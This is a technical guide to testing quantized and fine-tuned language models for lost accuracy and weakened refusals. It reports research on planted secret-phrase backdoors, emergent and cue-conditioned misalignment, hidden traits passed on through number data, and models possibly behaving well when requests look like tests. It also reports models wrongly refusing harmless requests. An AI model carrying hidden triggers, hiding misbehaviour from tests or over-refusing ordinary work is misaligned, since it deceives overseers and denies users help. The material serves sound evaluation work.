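Qamar and colleagues propose comparing the probabilities of every possible next token. Their measure is the total variation distance,

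TVD = ½ Σᵥ |P(v) − Q(v)|

where P and Q are the probabilities that the original and the compressed model give to token v. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with nothing in common. Two 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.1% and 32.2% on MMLU, but their distances from the original were 0.221 for the older Q4_0 format and 0.055 for Q4_K, which keeps more bits for sensitive parts.

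The distance works better for comparing formats of one model than for comparing different models. In Q4_0, Mistral 7B lost 1.9 points on the common-sense test PIQA with a distance of 0.030, while Llama lost 0.1 points with a distance of 0.215. Compression flipped 4.08% of the answers in each model.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) shows that two versions of a model can have equal accuracy yet answer different questions correctly. If each scores 60%, the share of questions that both answer correctly could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. For real compressed models, this share is usually far above 20%, but measuring it requires question-level results.

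### How much a good version loses

Kurtić and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Most of the team worked at Red Hat, which publishes compressed models. The 8B model averaged 74.06 across seven academic tests in BF16, 73.55 in FP8, 74.29 with 8-bit integers and 73.11 with 4-bit weights. The 405B model's four averages were all between 86.20 and 86.89. The 4-bit 8B model lost 1.7 points on RULER, a test with long inputs.

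A compressed model's accuracy depends a lot on how well it was compressed. An earlier study reported that the 405B model lost 10 points on a harder group of tests when compressed to 8-bit integers, and Kurtić and colleagues reduced the loss to 0.7 points with better settings. On HumanEval's programming problems, a 4-bit 8B model made with GPTQ scored 67.1%, and one made with AWQ scored 63.0%.

Kübler and colleagues later tested Red Hat's compressed models on about 25,000 questions. They found no evidence of a loss for FP8 versions of three models, but the 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.73 points lower, a drop too large to be chance. The two studies are compatible because a well-made 4-bit version loses little, but a large enough test can still detect that small loss.

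The 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7% in vLLM, against 57.2% for the original. The drop was much smaller when the researchers ran the same files in transformers, which suggested a fault in vLLM. Anyone who compresses a model therefore has to test the compressed files in the engine that people will use.

### Longer reasoning and different mistakes

Lian and colleagues compared compressed reasoning models with their BF16 originals on six tests of mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning. The table gives some of their results. The last column is the average increase in reasoning length.

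| Model | Format and method | Average accuracy (%) | Extra reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | BF16 | 72.5 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 4-bit GPTQ | 71.6 | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3-bit GPTQ | 67.1 | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3-bit AWQ | 45.7 | 276.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | BF16 | 74.8 | – |
| Qwen3-30B | 4-bit GPTQ | 74.6 | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3-bit GPTQ | 74.7 | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3-bit AWQ | 68.4 | 32.8% |

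The 3-bit GPTQ version of Qwen3-30B is the clearest example of a drawback that accuracy scores miss, since it kept its accuracy but needed 19% more tokens. Longer replies can also cancel the speed gain. Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds to finish one test in BF16 and 292 seconds in 4 bits, even though 4-bit software typically produced tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. Each test had at most 100 questions and the researchers didn't rerun the original models, so a 4% increase could be noise. The 3-bit increases are much larger, and with GPTQ they appeared on all six tests for both models.

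Quantizing Qwen3-4B to 3 bits with GPTQ cut its accuracy on a tool-use test from 52.1% to 31.4%, but the average number of tool calls per task only fell from 7.56 to 7.36. Lian and colleagues' conclusion that compression leaves tool use nearly unchanged therefore holds only for how often the model calls tools.

At 2 bits, reasoning can fail in another way. According to *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), the model often reaches the correct answer but doesn't stop and give it as final. Raising the output limit wouldn't fix this, but it would affect how the failure appears in the scores.

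Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026), in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, examined whether compression changes the kinds of mistakes a model makes. They collected 30,000 replies from five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters in FP32, FP16 and the 4-bit format NF4, and used a larger model to sort the replies by type of reasoning. Accuracy fell by at most 3.1 percentage points. But in Llama 3.2 3B, the share of wrong answers that skipped necessary steps rose from 44% in FP32 to 78% in NF4, while the share in which one early error spread through otherwise sound reasoning fell from 15.8% to 0.2%.

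The evidence for this shift is weak. When a second model repeated the sorting on a sample, its labels matched none of the first model's labels for spreading errors and 81% of those for skipped steps. Two of the answers published as examples of wrong answers are correct, including one that says a car travels 150 miles in 2.5 hours at 60 miles an hour. The researchers also report that Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer correct answers with incomplete reasoning after compression, but nearly all of that change had already happened in FP16. The study is a good reason to read a sample of wrong answers from both versions, but its percentages need confirmation.

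Even switching from one 16-bit format to another changes a model's replies. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same weights in BF16 and FP16 on ordinary benchmark questions with greedy decoding. Between 49% and 100% of the replies differed, depending on the model and test. For Qwen2.5-3B, 19% of GSM8K answers flipped. On HumanEval, only 26.2% of that model's programs were identical, but 97.6% had the same result when run. The original model therefore has to be run in the format it was released in, or the comparison will also include the effect of changing the format.

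### Refusals

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, searched for inputs that a model refuses in one number format and answers harmfully in another. They succeeded in 84% of attempts on average between BF16 and FP16. They built the inputs to cause disagreement, so the result shows that such cases exist but does not measure how often ordinary users would encounter one.

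The best measurements of how compression affects refusals on ordinary lists of harmful requests are for the attention cache. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) kept the weights of eleven models in 16 bits, compressed only the cache, and counted how many of the original refusals turned into compliance. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, but its perplexity rose by only 3%, so the usual check of perplexity would have missed the change. Gemma 2 9B was almost unaffected at 3 bits but lost 91.8% of its refusals at 2 bits.

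Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits, but its perplexity had already risen sharply at 6 bits, so any quality test would have caught that failure. The FP8 cache that vLLM offers is a more practical concern. With it, the model lost 7.1% of its refusals in the more precise of two FP8 layouts and 30.3% in the other. With a simulated 8-bit integer cache, it lost only 0.2%, so "8-bit cache" is too vague a description for a safety claim.

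Compressing a model's weights can also make it refuse fewer harmful requests. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) gave 450 harmful medical requests to five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With 4-bit weights, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell by 17.8% relative to the original, although its score on the medical exam questions of MedQA fell only from 59.6% to 58.9%. Meditron-7B's refusal rate had a larger relative fall of 28.3%, but this was a change from 10.2% to 7.3%, since the original model already refused few requests. Qwen's score on emergency cases fell by 26.8%, but the researchers treat this result as preliminary because it comes from only 19 cases, which the model graded itself.

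Compression can make a model more compliant, but *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that it can also strengthen refusal. Xu and colleagues found both effects in one model. With a 2-bit cache, Yi 1.5 9B complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, and its refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%. A test that contained only harmful requests would have missed the rise in refusals of harmless ones.

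### A test procedure

These results suggest the following order of work for someone who wants to release or adopt a compressed model.

1. Run the original checkpoint twice in its released format. The first run is the reference, and the second gives the ordinary flip rate.
2. Run the compressed version under the same inference protocol, including the cache format. If it needs a different engine, run the original on that engine too where possible.
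3. Include tasks with long outputs, such as competition mathematics, at the full output limit. If the cache is compressed, add long inputs.
4. Test tool calls by whether the model completes the task, since the number of calls may stay the same when accuracy collapses.
5. Test each language that users will need and report it separately. Oladri and colleagues used only English, and most of the other tests above are in English too, so they give little assurance about other languages.
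6. Send both harmful and harmless requests, including some conversations of several turns, and count changes in each direction. If none of 300 earlier refusals turns into compliance, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.
7. Count flips in both directions and compare them with the flips between the two reference runs.
8. Compare the average output length and the share of replies that reach the limit.
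9. Accept or reject the version by margins set before the first run, with a separate margin for each kind of task.

In the last step, a modifier can accept the version if every confidence interval lies inside its margin, and reject it if any interval lies wholly beyond the margin on the harmful side. Otherwise, the modifier needs to test it on more questions. If 12% of items flip and the margin is two points, the earlier formula gives about 2,570 questions.

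Kübler and colleagues suggest a shorter test for people who check many versions. They ran the original model ten times at a low temperature on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro and removed the questions whose mark never changed. This cut almost half the questions but kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips caused by 4-bit compression. The shorter test is suitable for detecting deterioration, but it exaggerates the size of a drop in score, so a margin chosen for the full test no longer applies.

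### A compressed version of Kimi K3

The model card for VESSL AI's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8* is more careful than a bare claim of equal quality, but it covers only a small part of this procedure. The company converted Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, for use with SGLang. Moonshot had already used quantization-aware training to prepare K3 for MXFP4, a 4-bit format, so the conversion replaces one 4-bit format with another. The new version has one scale for every 128 weights instead of every 32, and fixed scales for 8-bit activations. The card doesn't name the data used to set those fixed scales.

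An exact inventory of 249,694 weight tensors (the blocks in which the file stores its numbers) shows which are in 4 bits and confirms that the conversion left the others at their original precision. To check accuracy, vessl compares four scores with the published results for K3.

| Test | Items | Converted model | Published K3 | Difference | Two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 92.9 | 93.5 | −0.6 | ±3.6 |
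| MMMU-Pro, images | 1,730 | 80.3 | 81.6 | −1.3 | ±1.9 |
| AA-LCR, long documents | 100 | 82.0 | 74.7 | +7.3 | ±7.7 |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 288 | 56.9 | 58.7 | −1.8 | ±5.8 |

All four differences are smaller than two standard errors, so a complete breakdown on these tasks is very unlikely, but this doesn't show that the two versions are equivalent. Even by vessl's own margins, the results are compatible with a fall of 4.2 points on GPQA and 7.6 on SciCode.

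The margins are approximate because they are based on the standard error of the converted model's score, as if the published score were exact. If the published GPQA score came from a single independent run with a similar error, the margin for the difference would be about ±5.2 points. Question-by-question results from both versions would probably narrow that margin, but the card doesn't include them.

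The evaluation set-up is a bigger problem, because vessl used a different harness from the one behind the published scores. vessl warns that the 7.3-point gain on AA-LCR is not an improvement, because it had not checked the model that graded the answers. A set-up that can add several points to one score could also hide a similar loss in another. A control run of the original model on vessl's harness would have removed most of this doubt, and it was feasible because vessl ran both versions on the same sixteen H200 processors for its speed test.

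In that test, the converted model produced 17.9% more tokens per second on 24 requests with replies of 256 tokens. K3 always reasons before it answers, so real replies are often much longer. If the conversion made replies 18% longer, they would take about as long to generate as before. The card doesn't report output length.

The card also has no results for refusals, tool calls, different languages or flips. Its serving command stores the attention cache in the same FP8 layout that reduced Qwen2.5-7B's refusals by 7.1%. K3 has a different attention design and may not be affected, but a user would have to test that before relying on the converted model to refuse harmful requests.

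## Checking a model after fine-tuning

A compressed model should behave like its original, so any difference is undesirable. A fine-tuned model is harder to check because fine-tuning is meant to change its behavior. A hospital that trains a model on medical conversations wants different answers to medical questions, but it presumably wants the model to refuse dangerous requests as reliably as before. The tests have to show that the intended change happened and that little else changed.

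### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

A fine-tuning dataset usually consists of conversations, each with a user message u, a desired reply a and perhaps a system prompt s. If θ stands for the original weights and Δθ for the change to them, training looks for the change that minimises

−Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Fine-tuning makes the desired replies more probable. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a new checkpoint as large as the original.

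Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to some of the model's weight matrices. Where the original model uses a matrix W, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + c × B × A

B is a tall matrix with r columns and A is a wide matrix with r rows, where r is the adapter's rank. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights. A rank-32 adapter for it has 262,144, 1.6% as many. Whoever fine-tunes the model can publish the adapter as a small separate file or merge it into the weights. A separate adapter works as intended only with the checkpoint it was made for, so its release has to include that checkpoint's hash.

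The multiplier c is easy to leave out of the record. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) used a rank of 32 and an alpha of 64, with a variant of LoRA that divides alpha by the square root of the rank, so c was about 11.3. Under the usual rule, which divides alpha by the rank itself, c would be 2. Someone who copied the rank and alpha but not the rule would train a noticeably different model.

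Adapters change few parameters, but they don't reliably preserve the rest of a model's behaviour. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared several parameter-efficient methods and found that they could preserve, weaken or improve safety. The effect depended much more on the method and the original model than on the training settings.

### Why training on one task affects others

The formula above includes only the training examples, so it does not penalize changes to the model's other answers. All answers depend on the same weights, so an adjustment that makes the desired reply to a billing question more likely can also change the reply to a request for a weapon.

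Fine-tuning seems to disturb refusals especially easily. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several proposed reasons, including that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply and depends on a small share of the weights. Suppose a model has only two possible openings for its reply to a harmful request, and the refusal has a probability of 55%. Under greedy decoding, the model always refuses. Fine-tuning on thousands of harmless examples in which the assistant starts answering immediately could lower that probability to 45%. The model would then never refuse, even though no example taught it to help with anything harmful.

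### Refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured early on how fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch (one pass through the data) on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. They then gave the model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade the replies. The share with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the categories where safety consistently weakened most.

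Safety results can vary when fine-tuning or testing is repeated. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Alpaca and on Dolly, a similar dataset. They repeated each training run with five random seeds and tested the models on the 440 unsafe requests of SORRY-Bench. Both models complied with more requests after training on either dataset, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, compliance ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed alone. One fine-tuned model, given the same request for abuse of Asian students twice, rebuked the user once and wrote the abuse the other time.

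Fraser and colleagues describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the versions that the developers released without that training. If they used those versions, the rise in compliance is weak evidence that fine-tuning removes refusals, because a model that has never learned to follow instructions may fail to comply for that reason alone. The spread between seeds is informative whichever versions they used.

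In another experiment, Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in both datasets and then trained it on its own answers. The model complied with unsafe requests only slightly more often than before training, and far less often than after training on human-written answers. This suggests that unfamiliar content or style in the data, rather than the training process itself, causes most of the increase in unsafe compliance. GPT-4o-mini became safer after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, probably because OpenAI had added its own safeguards.

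Fine-tuning on ordinary business data can also greatly weaken a model's refusals. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes training chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real message pairs from booking support. Strong refusals on SORRY-Bench fell from an average of 42.6% to single digits, and the damage was worst when the messages still contained personal information.

The language of the data also matters. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers hundreds of small models fine-tuned on harmless data in nine languages. Llama models tended to comply with more harmful requests afterwards, while Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B complied with fewer. Compliance rose fourfold in some combinations of training and test language. The changes in compliance had little relation to changes in general ability.

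### Harmful answers to harmless questions

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning can also cause misaligned answers to questions unrelated to the training task. They call this emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with replies that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. Then they asked it open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A grading model classified 20% of the answers as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Some answers recommended violence or asserted that AI should enslave humans.

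Training on secure code did not have this effect. In the original tests, training on the same insecure code also did not have it when the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the replies matters more than their content. They also found that the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so the models could have passed a check that tested only refusals.

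Other groups have since produced the effect by fine-tuning models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. Betley and colleagues report misalignment rates of up to 40% in those studies and about 50% for GPT-4.1 in their own. They caution that their tests may not predict practical harm and that most of the training sets were at least partly synthetic.

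The reported rate also depends a lot on the grader. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored identical replies with different graders and thresholds, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. The rate depended partly on whether a score exactly on the threshold counted. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd data. Of its coherent replies, 5.88% were misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on toilet humour. A rate of 5% after training on bad advice might therefore have little to do with the advice being bad.

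Domingues and colleagues addressed several of these problems in a benchmark called EMERGE. It measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), discrimination and dangerous content, on 3,202 test items. Items from the same subject area as the training data don't count. If r is the original model's rate of a bad behaviour and r′ the rate after training, the benchmark reports

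Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 50% to 60% gives 0.2, because the behaviour has used up a fifth of the room it had to get worse.

They trained eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Averaged over datasets and behaviours, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost 6.7 points of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence rather than misalignment. Because of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, the adapter left an important part of 48 of its 64 layers untouched, so its low Δ may be due to this adapter rather than robustness to the data. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training seed, and Fraser and colleagues showed how much a second seed can change the results.

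For twelve of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The controls hardly changed on the eight behaviours, which is some reassurance for people who fine-tune on good data.

A single misalignment rate missed much of what had changed. On the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used, the eight models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average rate of 0.00, yet discrimination had risen by 0.18 on the EMERGE scale. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The rate did track the overall size of the change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, so the questions are a reasonable way to detect that a model has changed but a poor guide to which behaviours changed.

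Researchers disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. Some have found internal features resembling a "toxic persona" that narrow training strengthens. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) treats the effect as ordinary generalisation, related to how similar the original model's internal representation of a question is to its representations of the training prompts. Whether or not this second account is complete, it is a good reason to pay extra attention during testing to questions that resemble the training data.

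### Fine-tuned models in circulation

Most of these experiments use models that researchers trained for the purpose. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) instead audited models that others had published on Hugging Face. They compared twelve small models with the instruction-tuned version from the same family, using 15 benchmarks and a majority vote of three graders. The table shows the change in points for seven of them, where positive numbers are improvements.

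| Model | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama) | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| code-instruct (Llama) | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama) | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent (Llama) | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
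| DynaGuard-1.7B (Qwen) | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (Qwen) | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

All twelve models lost general ability, but some of their safety scores rose and others fell. Qwen3-1.7B-FC looks much safer than its original in the first two columns, but the third shows that it also wrongly rejects far more ordinary requests.

The audit's averages for eight Llama models include Meta's own base model, which is not a fine-tune of the instruct version. Han and Takahashi report mean losses of 4.9 points on harmful requests and 4.8 on cyber misuse. Without the base model, these losses are 3.1 and 0.6 points, while the loss of general ability falls only from 9.5 to 9.0 points. The sample also includes models that people made unsafe on purpose, and it favours well-documented ones, so it can't show how common each kind of change is on Hugging Face.

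Results for medical models are mixed as well. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested models controlling a simulated hospital robot with 270 harmful instructions. Of 14 medical models, seven broke ethical rules less often than their general-purpose counterparts and seven did not (p = 0.451). The UltraMedical models improved, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models got worse. MedGemma got worse at 4 billion parameters and better at 27 billion.

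*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test that uses multi-turn medical conversations in Japanese, found lower safety scores after fine-tuning at both sizes of II-Medical. II-Medical-8B, which was fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B, scored 4.50, compared with 5.60 for the original. At 32 billion parameters, the fine-tuned model scored 4.85 and the original 6.40.

Whether a model appears safer or less safe after fine-tuning can depend on the test. In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. Harmless fine-tuning led to large changes in measured safety, and models often improved on one safety test while getting worse on another. These results suggest that nobody can predict the direction of the change without testing the particular model, so "fine-tuning weakens safety" is too strong as a general rule.

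### Reducing the side effects

The most obvious remedy is to add examples of refusals to the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. The share of replies that got the worst grade was 31.8% without refusal examples, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000. Examples beyond the first few hundred apparently didn't help, and even the best result was far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

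Safety examples can also make a model refuse harmless requests. According to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), this happened more often when the example replies explicitly stated a refusal. Replies that gave only the reason a request was harmful led to the fewest wrong refusals, with about the same safety. The difference held for models from 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the length of the replies didn't explain it.

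Another approach, recommended in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), is to fine-tune without a safety prompt (a system prompt that tells the model to avoid harm) and add one when people use the model. This greatly reduced unsafe behaviour in Llama 2-Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo after fine-tuning on mathematics, medical and general data.

The chat template used in training can affect a model's safety. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) examines this in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs. The study used the same harmless training data throughout and varied the share of examples formatted with the chat template. The larger that share, the more harmful requests the trained model answered. Mixing examples with and without the template was safer than using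 it for all of them, but no safer than leaving it out.

A safety prompt alone does not reliably fix an unsafe model. Nakao and Takemoto added one to the 17 models that had broken the rules most often, and the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The smaller MedGemma model refused 7.0% of harmless instructions without the prompt and 96.3% with it, which would make a robot that relied on it useless.

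Mixing in good data, or training on it afterwards, has also reduced emergent misalignment on the usual tests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that this may only hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, it was still 22.3%.

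Further training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations did not fully remove this misalignment either. Dubiński and colleagues also retested fine-tuning on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. This fine-tuning made GPT-4.1 misaligned when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose, which the original tests had missed. They still consider remedies such as further training worthwhile, because these also lower the rate of misalignment when the cue is present. Anyone who uses such a remedy should test the model with and without cues from the original data.

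### A validation procedure

Before training starts, the modifier should make the reference run with the exact checkpoint they will train, and save the checkpoint's hash, the full inference protocol and every reply. If that checkpoint has had no instruction training, the developer's instruct version is a useful second reference, because users will expect the fine-tuned model to behave similarly. The table lists the minimum set of tests.

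| Area | What to send | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Target task | New examples, absent from the training data | A gain larger than the variation between runs |
| General ability | Mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following tests | Losses outside the target task |
| Harmful requests | A general list and one for the model's own field | Refusals lost and gained, by category |
| Harmless requests | Ordinary requests that merely sound risky | Wrong refusals |
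| Honesty | Questions with known answers, including some where the user is mistaken | Invented facts, deception and agreement with the mistake |
| Format | Ordinary conversation and any format the application requires | Incoherent or unreadable replies |

The list of harmful requests for the model's own field is the easiest to neglect, but general tests can miss failures that it would reveal. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a model trained on 1,035 loan decisions to assess credit risk. Its refusal rate on general tests fell by only four points, but it refused none of the hostile prompts about fair lending, and 96% of its replies to them used protected characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision.

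Honesty deserves its own test because other measures track it poorly. In the EMERGE results, deception rose in every model and changed more than any other behaviour in nine of the thirteen datasets. Fine-tuning can also cause more basic problems with format. When Betley and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder on their coding data, it answered every question with code, including questions about its wishes.

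All these tests should use the chat template, system prompt and temperature that users will have. The Llama models that Fraser and colleagues tested complied with more unsafe requests on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, so testing only at 0 would have made them look safer. The modifier should also test the final files, after merging the adapter and applying any compression, on the intended inference engine, because changing the engine alone can change a safety score.

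Sampling several replies per request with different seeds shows how one checkpoint behaves, which is what its users need to know. Repeating the training with different seeds shows whether the recipe reliably produces such a model, which matters to anyone who will retrain it on new data or wants to claim that a dataset is safe. If the modifier trains five models and releases the one with the best safety score, that score probably overstates the model's safety. Testing the released model on a fresh set of requests would correct for this.

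A person should check the grader. Nakao and Takemoto read 45 graded replies, five from each category, and found their own judgments consistent with the automatic ones. That is a sensible start, but the grader's error rate could exceed 6% even if all 45 grades were correct. Reading every reply whose grade changed between the two versions of the model, plus a random sample of the rest, is more efficient. Incoherent replies need particular care because a grader may count nonsense as either a refusal or compliance. In the EMERGE study, the share of coherent replies from Qwen3-8B fell by 26.5 percentage points after training.

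The modifier has to set a margin for each area before seeing any results. For harmful requests, a margin on the average loss isn't enough. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) points out that a model can stay within that margin while getting much worse on a small share of prompts, because the many easy prompts offset the losses. One solution is to add a second, wider margin for each category of harm.

### A worked refusal test

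Suppose a modifier sends the same 300 harmful requests to a model once before fine-tuning and once after, under the same protocol. The original model refuses 291 and the fine-tuned model refuses 276. The fine-tuned model complies with 18 requests that the original refused, and refuses 3 that the original complied with.

| | Refused after | Complied after |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused before** | 273 | 18 |
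| **Complied before** | 3 | 6 |

The refusal rate fell from 97% to 92%, a drop of (18 − 3)/300, or 5 points. The paired standard error is

SE = √(18 + 3 − (18 − 3)²/300) / 300 = 4.5 / 300 = 1.5 points

The 95% interval for the decline is 5 ± 1.96 × 1.5, or roughly 2 to 8 points. It excludes zero, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance. The exact one-sided test supports this, with a p-value below 0.001.

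If the modifier had set a margin of 3 points, these results would not show whether the drop exceeded it. The 95% interval includes a drop of 2 points, which would be acceptable, and one of 8, which would not. The 90% interval from the equivalence test, about 2.5 to 7.5 points, also includes 3, so the model would not pass, but the modifier could not conclude that it fails. With about 650 requests and the same proportions, the lower end of the 95% interval would be just above 3 points, and the model would fail.

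The modifier can read the 18 requests that the model no longer refuses, which may be more useful than collecting more data to narrow the interval. If they are borderline requests for medical advice, the change may be tolerable in a medical model. If 10 of them come from a single category of 30 requests, the model has stopped refusing a third of that category, and the 5-point average drop is misleading.

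The original model complied with 9 of the 300 requests and the fine-tuned model complied with 24, nearly three times as many. For an application that receives many harmful requests, that ratio is probably a better guide than the 5-point drop in the refusal rate. Even a 3-point margin would have allowed compliance to double.

### What such tests miss

A test can only find behaviour that its prompts bring out. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o fine-tuned on this data gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip" was changed to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. A modifier who knows the training data can write test prompts that use its topics, wording and formats. Someone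 who downloads the finished model usually can't, which is a good reason for modifiers to describe their data.

Deliberately planted triggers are even harder to detect. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. It gave the most harmful kind of reply to 4.2% of harmful requests without the phrase, close to the original model's 1.8%, but to 63.3% of those with it. No standard list of test requests would contain the phrase. A clean result therefore gives much less assurance about a model from an unknown source than about one the tester trained.

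Inspecting the training data helps, but it can also miss problems. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed those with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, though a person reading the data would have seen only numbers.

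A model may also behave well because the requests resemble a test. Published requests have a familiar style, and some may have been in the original model's training data. Domingues and colleagues could not rule this out for their own test items. The fishing questions show that a small cue can switch a behaviour on, and signs of a test could similarly switch it off. New requests modelled on real use and kept out of public datasets reduce this risk but can't remove it, because a model could still respond to an unusually neat harmful request as it would to a test.

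Modifiers often start a fine-tuned version's model card by copying the original's, so the new card's safety results describe a different set of weights. Han and Takahashi found that safety notes on cards could not replace testing, because models with such notes ranged from almost unchanged to much worse. In the worked example, a copied card would give a refusal rate of 97% for a model that refuses 92%. Whatever the law requires, modifiers should rerun the tests or state that the figure is for the original checkpoint.

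## Writing the model card

A model card must include the inference protocol, the test results and the checks on any altered version, because it is often the only document people read before they run a model. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Factors are the groups and conditions that might affect how well a model works, such as the age of the people in a photograph, and the quantitative analyses give separate results for each.

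"Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives two worked examples, a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores comments for toxicity. Each returns one result per input and has no chat template, temperature or output limit to set. A developer can therefore fill in all nine sections of the paper's model card for a language model and still leave out most of what others need to reproduce the model's behaviour.

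### The Hugging Face format

On Hugging Face, the card is the README.md file in the same repository as the weights. Most of it is free text, but a block at the top holds named fields that software can read. Hugging Face uses tags from this block to index models for search (Chakraborti, Prestoza et al., *Responsible AI in the OSS*, 2025). The table shows how an imaginary clinic might fill in the main fields for its fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B.

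| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| license | apache-2.0 | Lets people filter models by licence |
| base_model | Qwen/Qwen3-8B | Links the model to its original |
| base_model_relation | finetune | Separates fine-tuned models from adapters, quantized copies and merged models |
| datasets | example-clinic/triage-chats | Links to the training data |
| model-index | Accuracy of 0.71 on a named dataset and split | Displays a test result |

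None of these fields holds a complete inference protocol. Some settings are in other files, such as generation_config.json, and the developer has to put the rest in the card's text. The results field has room for a score, a dataset and a metric, so the card should also link to the full result record.

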